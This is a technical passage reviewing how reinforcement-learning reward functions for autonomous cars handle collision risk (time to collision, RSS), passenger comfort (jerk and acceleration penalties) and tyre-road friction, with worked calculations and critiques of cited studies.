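Mamdoohi and colleagues compared headway and time to collision in 6,656 cases of one vehicle following another on an Iranian freeway. Headway was below two seconds in 277 cases, and time to collision was below 1.5 seconds in 21. Only 17 cases were below both thresholds, so the measures disagreed on 260 of the 277 cases with a short headway. The study didn't compare either measure with crashes, so the counts can't show which one predicts crashes better.

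Time to collision has a blind spot of its own. In the steady case, suppose the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind brakes equally hard one second later. The car behind hits it at about 25 km/h, although there was no time to collision to measure until the braking began. The same time to collision can also call for very different responses. To avoid a crash, the car must brake at

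(v_r − v_f)/(2 × time to collision).

With a time-to-collision of two seconds, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash is a gentle 1.25 m/s² if the car is closing at 5 m/s, but a hard 5 m/s² if it is closing at 20 m/s.

Designers usually apply the penalty only below a threshold time to collision (TTC). If the threshold is two seconds, a constant penalty gives the car no reward for raising its TTC from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* instead uses log(TTC/2) below two seconds, and *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) uses (TTC/threshold)² − 1. The table shows both of these penalties for a two-second threshold, with log taken as the natural logarithm.

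| Time to collision | Logarithmic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | −0.29 | −0.44 |
| 1.0 s | −0.69 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 s | −1.39 | −0.94 |
| 0.1 s | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Like the distance penalty, the quadratic penalty flattens out just before a crash. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit, so unless the designer caps it, a single very close call can outweigh the rest of the reward.

The choice of threshold also affects how safe a trained car looks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to follow others and counted a drive as dangerous if the minimum time to collision fell below five seconds. 8% of the trained car's drives were dangerous, compared with 35% of the human drives in their recordings. But their reward included time to collision, so the test measured something the car was trained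 to improve. The high share of human drives counted as dangerous also suggests that the threshold is well above what most people would call a close call.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, covers the case that time to collision misses, in which the vehicle ahead brakes without warning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS sets the following distance by assuming that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably could, while the car behind is slow to react and then brakes only moderately. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

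d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the weakest braking the rear car might then apply;
- b_max, the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

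Intel suggests a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s² as conservative starting values. If both cars are driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the minimum gap is

25 + 1.75 + 101.5 − 39.1 = 89 metres.

This is a headway of 3.6 seconds, nearly twice the two-second rule. If every car kept this gap and was 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 955 cars an hour, compared with about 1,640 under the two-second rule. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions about braking. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² as well, the gap would shrink to 38 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would grow to 128 metres.

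Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe these parameters as a trade-off between safety and useful driving, and argue that regulators should set them. Intel warns that driving in dense traffic becomes impossible if the two braking values are too far apart. But by Intel's own figures, a modern car can brake at 12 m/s² and the suggested limit is 8 m/s², so a front car braking at full power would violate the assumption used to calculate the safe distance.

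Under RSS, when the gap becomes too small, the car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, software that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions in the direction of travel. The guarantee doesn't cover crashes that other drivers cause, such as a neighbour swerving into a car that has traffic on every side and can't move away.

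### Near misses and standing still

If a reward penalises only crashes, a car that passes a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare receives the same reward as one that leaves a metre and a half. Highway-env relies on occasional crashes to teach the car to keep its distance, but in this example that works only if the simulated cyclists sometimes swerve. If they always ride in a straight line, a 10-centimetre gap is safe in the simulator, and the car does not learn to leave more.

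A risk penalty lowers the reward for a close pass even when no collision follows. But as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, risk begins to rise as soon as the car moves off, and the car has to move to reach its destination. If the penalty outweighs the reward for progress, the best policy is to stay parked, and if it is too small, near misses again carry almost no penalty.

A threshold reduces the problem by removing the penalty when danger is low, but the designer still has to decide how much danger counts as ordinary driving. At 25 m/s, a car following the two-second rule leaves a gap of 50 metres, while RSS with Intel's values requires 89 metres. A reward that penalised every gap shorter than the RSS distance would continuously penalise ordinary motorway traffic.

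### A risk penalty tested at intersections

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning work that used RSS. The following year, in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, they and three co-authors built it into a reward function themselves. While the car is driving, its reward at each step is

R = progress + risk + 0.25 × style + 0.0625 × comfort + rules.

Progress is the distance the car covers towards its destination in one step, divided by the most it could cover, so it is at most 1. Risk lies between about −1 and 0. Style penalises departures from the desired speed and the lane centre, comfort penalises harsh movements, and the car loses 1 point for breaking a traffic rule. The researchers gave progress a high weight because the car could learn never to move with a low one.

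When the drive ends, a final reward replaces the sum. The car receives up to 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 50 for leaving the road. The penalty for a collision is 25 points at a standstill and rises linearly to 50 at the top speed of 6 m/s. There is no penalty for running out of time, so that the car can wait at an intersection when it needs to.

The risk term is the average of two penalties, both of which depend on how the actual clearance compares with a desired clearance. For a vehicle directly ahead, each penalty is

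1/(1 + s⁴)⁴,

where s is the actual clearance divided by the desired one. This gives 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. The full formula adds a similar term for sideways clearance. The first penalty uses a fixed desired clearance of 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the side, and the second calculates it from RSS. For vehicles on crossing paths, a logarithmic penalty based on time to collision replaces the second one, with a threshold of seven seconds and a cap. If several vehicles are nearby, only the one that poses the highest risk counts.

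The effect on speed is easiest to see when the car follows a vehicle moving at the desired speed of 4 m/s. The table uses the study's parameters and leaves out comfort.

| | Drive at 4 m/s | Drive at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Desired clearance under RSS | 4.7 m | 8.7 m |
| Progress reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Style penalty | 0 | −0.06 |
| Risk penalty with a 5 m gap | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Total with a 5 m gap | 0.65 | 0.61 |
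| Total with an 8 m gap | 0.67 | 0.88 |

With an 8-metre gap, the car earns more reward in that step by moving closer to the vehicle ahead. At 5 metres, the risk penalty outweighs the gain, and the car earns slightly more by matching that vehicle's speed. Without the risk term, driving faster would earn more in both cases until the car crashed.

The researchers tested the reward in CARLA, at intersections without traffic lights. The car used camera images and laser measurements to choose a target speed and a position in the lane, which separate software turned into a path. It trained on seven intersections with randomly placed vehicles and obstacles and was tested on three others. The researchers compared the complete reward with two reduced versions, one containing only progress and traffic rules and another that added style and comfort but not risk. Density is the number of vehicles and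 obstacles present as a share of the maximum.

| Density | Reward | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Average share of route completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Progress and rules | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 57% | 2.75 m/s |
| | Plus style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 72% | 3.26 m/s |
| | Complete | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 79% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | Progress and rules | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% | 49% | 2.59 m/s |
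| | Plus style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 60% | 3.13 m/s |
| | Complete | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 71% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | Progress and rules | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 43% | 2.42 m/s |
| | Plus style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 52% | 2.91 m/s |
| | Complete | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 63% | 2.78 m/s |

The researchers report that the complete reward cut collision rates by 21% on average, but do not explain the calculation. The figure matches the average percentage-point difference between the complete reward and the version with style and comfort. The relative reduction was about 42%.

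An increase in road departures offset part of that improvement. The version without the risk term almost never left the road, while the complete version did so in 7% to 13% of drives. The combined rate of collisions and road departures fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points, a little over half the fall in collisions alone. The researchers call the increase in departures a necessary trade-off in dense traffic between keeping a safe distance and finishing the task. The car probably swerved to gain clearance, since the risk term rewards distance from other vehicles but does not account for the road's edge.

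At these intersections, the car completed 7 to 11 percentage points more of its route with the risk penalty than without it, because fewer drives ended early in a crash. Its average speed rose only at the lowest density and fell slightly at the other two, so faster driving doesn't explain the gain. Almost none of its drives ran out of time, so the car wasn't avoiding risk by standing still.

The comparison is weaker evidence for this particular risk term, because neither of the reduced rewards contained any penalty for risk. The study therefore can't show whether RSS works better than a simple penalty for a short time to collision. The researchers report no repeated training runs, and the results come from three intersections in one simulated town, where the cars averaged about 10 km/h. Even the best version collided in a fifth of its drives at the lowest density, so all the cars compared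 were far from safe.

A lower collision rate in simulation cannot establish safety on real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car matches it would take more than a million hours on the road, and showing that it is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles. Any change to the software would require driving all of those miles again. Simulated miles are easier to accumulate, but a simulator that accurately predicts one policy's crash rate may fail for another, such as the policy produced by changing the reward function. The new policy might occasionally do something strange that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, while simulated drivers that aren't programmed to be confused carry on as normal.

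## Comfort terms and their conflicts with speed and braking

A car can avoid every collision and still throw its passengers about. Comfort terms discourage this by penalising strong or sudden acceleration. But strong acceleration also lets a car take a bend quickly or stop before it hits something, so a comfort term can reduce both speed and safety.

### What designers measure

Designers build comfort terms from five main quantities:

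- *Longitudinal acceleration* is the change in speed per second. It is negative when the car brakes.
- *Lateral acceleration* is what passengers feel as a sideways push in a bend. At speed v in a bend of radius r, it equals v²/r.
- *Jerk* is the change in acceleration per second. A car that goes from coasting to braking at 3 m/s² has a jerk of 30 m/s³ if it takes a tenth of a second, and 1.5 m/s³ if it takes two seconds.
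- *Steering rate* is how fast the steering angle changes. Some designers penalise large steering angles or repeated corrections instead.
- A *hard-braking count* is the number of times the car brakes harder than a chosen threshold.

Of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues cite, six penalise strong acceleration or braking, four penalise some aspect of steering, three penalise jerk and two penalise hard braking. Delavari and colleagues list four CARLA papers with a jerk penalty and five with a braking term.

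Abouelazm and colleagues consider the established vibration standard, ISO 2631-1, impractical as a reward because its rating depends on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height, while a self-driving car may carry different people on every trip, or nobody. The standard is also hard to apply in many simulators because they represent a car only by its position, heading, speed and steering angle, with no seat or suspension that could vibrate.

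### When jerk costs nothing

Nine of the papers in the review have no comfort term. Asking for comfort in the task description doesn't guarantee one either. Han, Yang and colleagues had a language model write rewards for highway-env in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (2024). They give "safe, comfortable driving" as an example of the task description, but the reward they print contains only collision, speed and lane terms. They counted a drive as a success if the car made 40 decisions without a collision, so an uncomfortable drive could still succeed.

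Without a comfort term, the reward does not favor smooth driving over rough driving. A car that switches every tenth of a second between accelerating and braking at 2 m/s² changes its speed by only 0.2 m/s each time. It earns almost the same speed reward as a car that cruises steadily, but its jerk is 40 m/s³.

In *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) trained a simulated car to join a freeway from a ramp at 22 to 27 m/s by controlling only its acceleration. Without a jerk penalty, the car had no collisions in about 19,000 test merges, but its jerk averaged 5.68 m/s³, nearly twice the 3 m/s³ that they treat as the maximum for comfort.

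Simulators that leave jerk unconstrained can also make a policy look safer than it is. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained in these simulators avoid collisions by braking and steering abruptly at the last second, most often just before sharp turns and narrow gaps. The acceleration and jerk are well beyond those of even aggressive human driving. They argue that the resulting safety scores measure how much the simulator permits rather than how well the policy drives.

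### Comfort costs time in bends

Suppose a designer limits lateral acceleration to 2 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the highest speed allowed is

v = √(2 × 50) = 10 m/s,

or 36 km/h. A right-angle turn on this radius is 79 metres long and takes 7.9 seconds. Doubling the limit to 4 m/s² would allow 14.1 m/s and save 2.3 seconds. A reward for speed alone favours the faster turn, or one faster still, as long as the car stays on the road. On a dry road, comfort usually sets a lower limit than grip does, but ice can reverse this ("Tyre-road friction and the speed worth driving").

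Most controllers for automated city driving avoid discomfort by capping the car's speed on sharply curved paths, according to *A Study of a Comfortable Vehicle Motion Predictive Control*. The planner must then check how smooth a path is before the car starts to follow it.

Limiting acceleration for comfort also makes trips longer. A car that accelerates from rest at a constant rate a falls v/(2a) seconds behind one that reaches speed v instantly. At 50 km/h, this delay is 3.5 seconds for an acceleration of 2 m/s² and 7 seconds for 1 m/s², so on a trip with ten stops, the gentler car arrives 35 seconds later.

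### A comfort cap on braking can cause a crash

At constant deceleration a, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, excluding reaction time. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs about 156 metres, while one braking at 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²) needs about 40. After 40 metres, the first car is still travelling at 78 km/h.

A limit on jerk increases stopping distance even if the car is eventually allowed to brake at full strength. With jerk capped at 3 m/s³, the car takes 2.6 seconds to reach 0.8 g of braking and needs about 70 metres to stop.

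The car can compensate by driving more slowly. To stop within 40 metres while braking at 2 m/s², it must approach at no more than 45 km/h. A strict comfort cap therefore works as a speed limit wherever something could suddenly block the road, and driving faster under that cap is dangerous.

A penalty is less strict than a cap, but a heavy one can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this by subtracting

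w · |jerk|/3

at every step of 0.1 seconds and training the car with different values of the weight w. A successful merge earned 1 point and a collision lost 1. With w at 0.00075, average jerk fell by 73%, to 1.52 m/s³, and the car still had no collisions. Above that weight, collisions appeared and became more frequent as w rose, while jerk fell only a little further. In one crash at the highest weight, 0.015, the car slowed down too little and ran into the vehicle ahead. The researchers think the jerk penalty was the likely cause.

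Their numbers support this explanation. Braking at the car's maximum of 4.5 m/s² and then releasing the brake changes its acceleration by 9 m/s² in total, which incurs a penalty of 30w points. Crashing instead of merging lowers the reward by 2 points. Counting only these terms and ignoring discounting, braking fully is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 15w, which is 1.1 percentage points at the lower weight and 22.5 at the higher one.

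The experiment is good evidence that a small jerk penalty can remove most of the roughness with little loss of safety. It can't rule out a small loss, since the true collision rate could still be about one in 6,000 merges even though none of the 19,000 merges ended in a collision. Lin and colleagues also warn that their algorithm can settle on a different policy each time, so small differences in results between weights may be due to chance.

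### Penalties, thresholds and exceptions

Most designers use a soft penalty, which lowers the reward for uncomfortable driving without forbidding it. Its effect depends on the shape of the penalty function. Suppose a car increases its braking by 3 m/s², either in a single step of 0.1 seconds or evenly over ten steps. The table gives the total penalty before any weighting.

| Penalty at each step | All in one step | Over ten steps |
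|---|---|---|
| Size of the jerk | 30 | 30 |
| Jerk squared | 900 | 90 |
| Fourth root of the jerk | 2.3 | 13.2 |

Lin and colleagues penalise the size of the jerk, which discourages needless changes in acceleration but does not favour making necessary changes gradually. Penalising the square of the jerk would do both. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* divides the jerk by its largest possible value and raises the result to the power of one quarter. Unless the exponent is a misprint, this penalty is smaller for one jolt than for a smooth change.

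A soft penalty on lateral acceleration also permits different levels of discomfort in different bends. Suppose a car drives for a fixed length of time at speed v, in m/s, and each second earns v points and loses 0.625 times the square of its lateral acceleration. In the 50-metre bend, it earns the most at 10 m/s, the same speed as under the 2 m/s² limit. In a 200-metre bend, the limit allows 20 m/s, but with the penalty the car earns the most at 25 m/s, where its lateral acceleration is 3.2 m/s².

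A threshold exempts ordinary movements from the comfort penalty. Without one, the penalty, like a risk penalty, gives the car an incentive to stay parked. Above the threshold, the penalty can grow or stay constant. A constant penalty for hard braking helps in an emergency because, once the car has crossed the threshold, braking harder adds no further penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues nevertheless warn that hard-braking penalties can conflict with safety, since the car may delay or avoid crossing the threshold.

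The third remedy is to suspend the comfort term in an emergency. The designer must define an emergency, and a careless definition rewards late braking. Suppose comfort stops counting when the time to collision falls below two seconds, and a car approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s. A comfortable stop at 2 m/s² takes 12.5 seconds. If the car instead keeps its speed until it is 50 metres from the queue and then brakes at 6.25 m/s², it stops at the same place 4.25 seconds sooner and incurs no comfort penalty. The safety terms must therefore penalize late braking by more than the car gains from it.

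Another option is to leave emergencies to separate software. Magdici and Althoff pair a comfortable car-following controller with a formally verified safety controller. The safety manoeuvre takes effect gradually, because most critical situations resolve themselves quickly. Their comfortable controller plans ahead by calculation and doesn't use reinforcement learning, but the same division could work with a learned one.

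Adding a comfort term doesn't necessarily make driving worse overall. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a planner trained on safety rewards alone avoided collisions well but made little progress. Adding a progress reward raised its overall score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Part of the last gain comes from training on the measure used in the test, because the score includes comfort. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives comfort a weight of 0.15 and progress a weight of 0.9, and reports that changing the weights made little difference. That result may not hold for other rewards ("How designers choose the weights").

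### The 2020 car-following study

An influential early attempt to combine all three aims came from Zhu and colleagues, who in 2020 published a revised version of their car-following study. At each step, the car received the sum of three terms with equal weights:

- for safety, log(TTC/4) when the time to collision was below four seconds, and zero otherwise;
- for efficiency, a score that peaked at about 0.65 for a headway of 1.26 seconds and fell for longer or shorter ones;
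- for comfort, −jerk²/3600.

The number 3,600 is the square of 60 m/s³, the largest jerk possible for a car that can switch from braking at 3 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s² in a tenth of a second.

The researchers took 1,341 cases of one car following another from 45 minutes of recordings on a California freeway in 2005. They trained a driving policy on 938 cases and tested it on the other 403. In each case, the leading car repeated its recorded movements while the policy controlled the follower. The follower crashed 447 times in 3,000 training drives, so the researchers added an override that braked at 3 m/s² whenever the gap fell below a calculated safe distance. With the override, the car had no collisions in training or testing.

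| | Average headway | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with override | 1.24 s | 0.63 m/s³ |
| Conventional adaptive cruise control | 1.23 s | 0.70 m/s³ |
| Human drivers | 1.61 s | 1.73 m/s³ |

The learned car followed more closely than the human drivers, with about a third of their jerk and longer times to collision. The cruise control came close on both measures in the table, but it solved an optimisation problem at every step and took 13 seconds of computing per case, compared with 0.05 seconds for the learned policy.

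The comfort term may not have produced the smooth ride. A steady jerk of 1.73 m/s³, the human average, would reduce the reward by only 0.0008 points per step, while the headway term can change it by up to 0.65. Keeping a constant headway behind a steadily moving car already requires fairly smooth driving. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version without the jerk term, so the study can't separate the two effects. By contrast, the comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* subtracts jerk² without dividing it by anything. If jerk is in m/s³, a jerk of 1.2 cancels the entire reward for driving at the speed limit.

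The safety result is also limited because the override assumes that neither car brakes harder than 3 m/s². If both cars are driving at 25 m/s, it allows a gap of 25 metres. If the leading car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 39 metres, leaving the follower 64 metres to stop. The follower needs 104 metres when braking at 3 m/s². The recordings came from an evening rush hour, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety in emergency stops at high speed.

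*Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Ma and Lai, 2024) later replaced the fixed headway target with one that adjusts during the drive, and reported improvements in safety and comfort.

### Comfort as a hard limit

Rothenhäusler and colleagues remove uncomfortable actions, so the policy can't trade comfort for speed. They use five limits that Bae and colleagues proposed, covering forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, and jerk in each direction. They test a normal set based on what seated passengers tolerate and an aggressive set based on the extremes of human driving.

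The same steering movement causes much more lateral jerk at higher speeds. At small steering angles and constant speed, lateral jerk is roughly the square of the speed times the steering rate, divided by the wheelbase. For a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and a jerk limit of 3 m/s³, the highest comfortable steering rate is about 19 degrees per second at 5 m/s and about half a degree per second at 30 m/s.

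PufferDrive, the simulator in the study, offers the policy 13 steering rates. If a designer spaces them evenly for driving at 5 m/s and clips any that are too fast, only three different rates remain at 30 m/s: left, straight on and right. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recalculate the permitted range every tenth of a second and spread the 13 choices across it. The middle choice repeats the previous command whenever the limits allow. The policy keeps fine control at high speed, but the same choice produces a different movement as the limits change, so the policy must also observe the current limits.

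The researchers tested the method on recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and on a slalom course of their own. Comfort violations stayed below 1%, and the car navigated better than cars that used clipped steering or controlled jerk directly. The simulator enforces the comfort limits, so the low violation rate is expected. The navigation result is more informative because it shows that how a designer imposes a comfort limit affects how well the car can drive within it.

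A hard limit also prevents the car from braking harder when nothing else would avoid a crash. The aggressive limits are well below what the car can physically do, so a policy trained under them must learn to slow down early. If a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop within the limits, it still needs an emergency brake that can override them.

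## Tyre-road friction and the speed worth driving

Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake in an emergency. Ice may offer an eighth of the grip of dry asphalt, so a speed that saves time safely on a dry road can make a crash unavoidable on ice. A reward for speed is the same in both conditions unless the designer accounts for grip in training.

### Grip and loss

The word "friction" covers two things that affect efficiency in opposite ways. *Grip* is the force a tyre can pass to the road before it slides, which is at most the friction coefficient μ times the load on the tyre. A car needs grip to speed up, brake and turn, so more grip allows a higher safe speed. *Loss* is the energy that goes into heating and wearing the tyres as they roll and slip, and more of it only makes the trip more expensive.

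Tyre grip is much greater than rolling resistance. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Sun, 2024) simulates a 1,860 kg electric saloon with a friction coefficient of 1.15 and a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.015. Its tyres can exert about 21,000 newtons on the road, while rolling resistance is only about 270 newtons. Air resistance adds about 240 newtons at 25 m/s (90 km/h), so cruising on a straight road uses about 2% of the available grip. If the friction coefficient falls to 0.1, the limit drops to about 1,800 newtons, still well above the 510 needed to cruise. The car can therefore hold motorway speed on ice, and its passengers may notice nothing wrong until it has to brake or turn.

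Rolling resistance uses about 0.08 kilowatt-hours per kilometre in this car. It doesn't affect the cheapest speed, as with the truck in "Speed, progress and efficiency are different quantities".

*Slip* is the difference between the speed of the tyre's tread and the speed of the car, as a share of the larger of the two. A driven wheel with 2% slip wastes 2% of the energy that reaches it, because the car moves 2% less far than the tread. Slip also wears the tyre, which adds to running costs but not travel time. But a tyre can't brake or accelerate a car without some slip. *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance* (Bullas, Andriejauskas et al., 2020) reports that grip typically peaks at 15 to 25% slip, then falls as the wheel locks and slides. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing a wheel before it locks.

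### Stopping distance

On a level road, the tyres can brake a car of mass m with a force of at most μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). Dividing by the mass gives a maximum deceleration of μg, so a heavy car and a light one with the same μ can slow down at the same maximum rate. Replacing a with μg in the braking distance v²/(2a) gives v²/(2μg).

The car also covers some distance before the brakes take effect. If this delay is τ seconds, then

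stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2μg).

The table gives the result for 25 m/s and a delay of half a second.

| Friction coefficient μ | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 m | 40 m | 52 m |
| 0.5 | 12.5 m | 64 m | 76 m |
| 0.2 | 12.5 m | 159 m | 172 m |
| 0.1 | 12.5 m | 319 m | 331 m |

A faster computer can shorten only the distance travelled before braking starts, which hardly matters on ice. The same drop in μ lengthens the braking distance much more when grip is low. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 6 metres, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 159 metres.

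Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured μ at two Swedish test sites in *Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty*. They braked cars hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system and calculated μ from the change in speed and the distance covered. It was about 1.0 on wet asphalt with summer tyres, 0.33 to 0.44 on packed snow, depending on the tyres and the place, and about 0.2 on a deliberately slippery basalt surface. A designer who assumes 0.8 for a good road therefore leaves some margin, at least with tyres and asphalt like these.

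Slopes affect braking distance most when grip is low. A 5% downhill gradient reduces the effective friction coefficient by about 0.05. This lengthens the braking distance from 40 metres to 42 at μ = 0.8, but doubles it to 637 metres at μ = 0.1.

### Top speeds for a clear view and for a bend

A car that can see D metres of clear road should be able to stop within D metres, in case something is standing just beyond its view. Setting the stopping distance equal to D and solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can:

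v = √((μgτ)² + 2μgD) − μgτ.

If grip and viewing distance both halve, this speed halves too. Heavy rain or snow can reduce both at once, so a rule that accounts for only one of them can leave the car driving much too fast.

In a bend of radius r, grip limits the lateral acceleration, v²/r, to μg, so the highest possible speed is

v = √(μgr).

| Friction coefficient μ | Top speed with 50 m of clear view | Top speed in a bend of 50 m radius |
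|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.4 m/s (88 km/h) | 19.8 m/s (71 km/h) |
| 0.5 | 19.8 m/s (71 km/h) | 15.7 m/s (56 km/h) |
| 0.2 | 13.1 m/s (47 km/h) | 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 0.1 | 9.4 m/s (34 km/h) | 7.0 m/s (25 km/h) |

On a dry road, a comfort limit of 2 m/s² keeps the car to 10 m/s in this bend, about half the speed that grip allows. When μ is below about 0.2, the maximum speed that grip allows is lower than the comfortable speed, so a car driving at the comfortable speed slides off the road.

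The top speed for a bend leaves no grip for braking. Braking pushes a tyre backwards and turning pushes it sideways, but the road supplies both through the same patch of rubber, and μ limits the combined force. The two forces act at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the limit:

a_brake² + a_turn² ≤ (μg)².

On a graph of braking against turning, the combinations that the tyres' grip allows fill a *friction circle*. Sideways acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, so turning at 90% of the bend's top speed uses 81% of the grip. That leaves √(1 − 0.81²), or 59%, for braking. At 70% of the top speed, 87% is left. Slowing slightly before a bend therefore makes much more grip available for braking.

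Bullas and colleagues point out that the real shape is not a perfect circle and varies with the surface, the tyre and the braking system. The formula also treats the car as a single point, although braking shifts weight onto the front wheels. It gives a reasonable estimate of the limit, but a designer shouldn't plan to use all the estimated grip on a public road.

### When driving faster moves fewer cars

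For a road authority, efficiency can mean *throughput*, the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. Higher speeds bring each car past sooner but also require longer gaps. Suppose every car leaves its full stopping distance to the car ahead. If ℓ is the length of a car plus the space between stationary cars, throughput in cars per second is

q = v/(ℓ + vτ + v²/(2μg)).

Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

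q = 1/(ℓ/v + τ + v/(2μg)).

At low speeds, the first term in the denominator dominates, because each car takes a long time to clear its own length. At high speeds, the last term dominates, because the gaps grow with the square of the speed. Throughput peaks where these two terms are equal:

v = √(2μgℓ).

The table uses ℓ = 7 metres and a delay of half a second.

| Friction coefficient μ | Speed with the highest throughput | Cars per hour at that speed | Cars per hour at 25 m/s |
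|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) | 1,960 | 1,520 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) | 1,640 | 1,080 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) | 1,140 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 m/s (13 km/h) | 840 | 270 |

On a busy road with μ = 0.2, slowing from 25 to 5.2 m/s would more than double the number of cars that get through. But if the road had room for everyone at 25 m/s, each passenger would spend longer on the road at the lower speed. A reward based on each car's own speed therefore doesn't measure throughput, and the two can differ greatly on slippery roads.

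These results depend on a severe assumption, which is that the car ahead may stop dead, as if it had hit a wall. Normally it needs a braking distance too. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, their braking distances cancel, and the gap only has to cover the delay:

q = v/(ℓ + vτ).

Throughput then rises with speed, reaching 4,600 cars an hour at 25 m/s and approaching a ceiling of 7,200. The formula no longer contains μ, so under this assumption the required gap is the same on ice as on a dry road. The formal safe-distance rule in "How collisions and risk enter the reward" lies between the two cases.

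Assuming that two cars brake equally is especially risky on snow. On one area of packed snow, Karyotakis and colleagues measured friction coefficients (μ) of 0.39 for studded tyres and 0.34 for European winter tyres at a starting speed of about 55 km/h. If those values held at 25 m/s, a car on the winter tyres would need 12 metres more to stop than a car on studded tyres. The same difference of 0.05 around a μ of 1.0 would add only 1.6 metres. Low grip therefore requires longer gaps even when the car ahead brakes normally, because small differences in friction between cars have a larger effect on stopping distance.

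### Friction as something the car observes

Software can adapt to grip only if it receives some information about it. Selvaraj, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Efficient, Safe and Comfortable Driving*, trained an adaptive cruise control that receives both μ and the slip of the wheels. It also observes the headway, how the headway is changing, and the acceleration of the car in front, which arrives by radio. Every tenth of a second, it chooses an acceleration between −2 and 1.47 m/s². The reward has three terms, each with an intended range of −1 to 1:

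- for efficiency, a score that peaks at a headway of 1.3 seconds and reaches −1 at 0.5 seconds;
- for comfort, a score that falls as jerk rises, and that drops out when the time to collision is four seconds or less;
- for stability, a score that falls as the wheels slip.

The researchers treat slip below 0.2 as stable. As printed, their stability formula goes outside the intended range, and it rewards slip during braking because their definition makes that slip negative. If one bracket is moved and the absolute value of slip is used, the formula falls from 1 with no slip to about zero at 0.2 and −1 for a locked wheel. They probably used this corrected version.

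The weights change during the drive. Each term gets a third of the weight when all three are within their ideal ranges or all three are outside them. If only one is outside, its weight rises to two thirds and the others fall to a sixth each, which gives the car more incentive to bring that term back into range.

The reward measures efficiency by the use of road space, and its ideal headway is 1.3 seconds regardless of grip, which is a gap of 26 metres at 20 m/s. Suppose two cars brake from that speed, the front one on a surface with μ = 0.8 and the rear one with all its wheels on a surface with μ = 0.35. The front car stops in 25 metres, while the rear car needs 68, including a half-second delay. The rear car would therefore need a gap of 43 metres to avoid a crash, but the efficiency term penalises a gap that large. The reward gives the software little reason to keep further back, even though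 the software has information on how slippery the road is.

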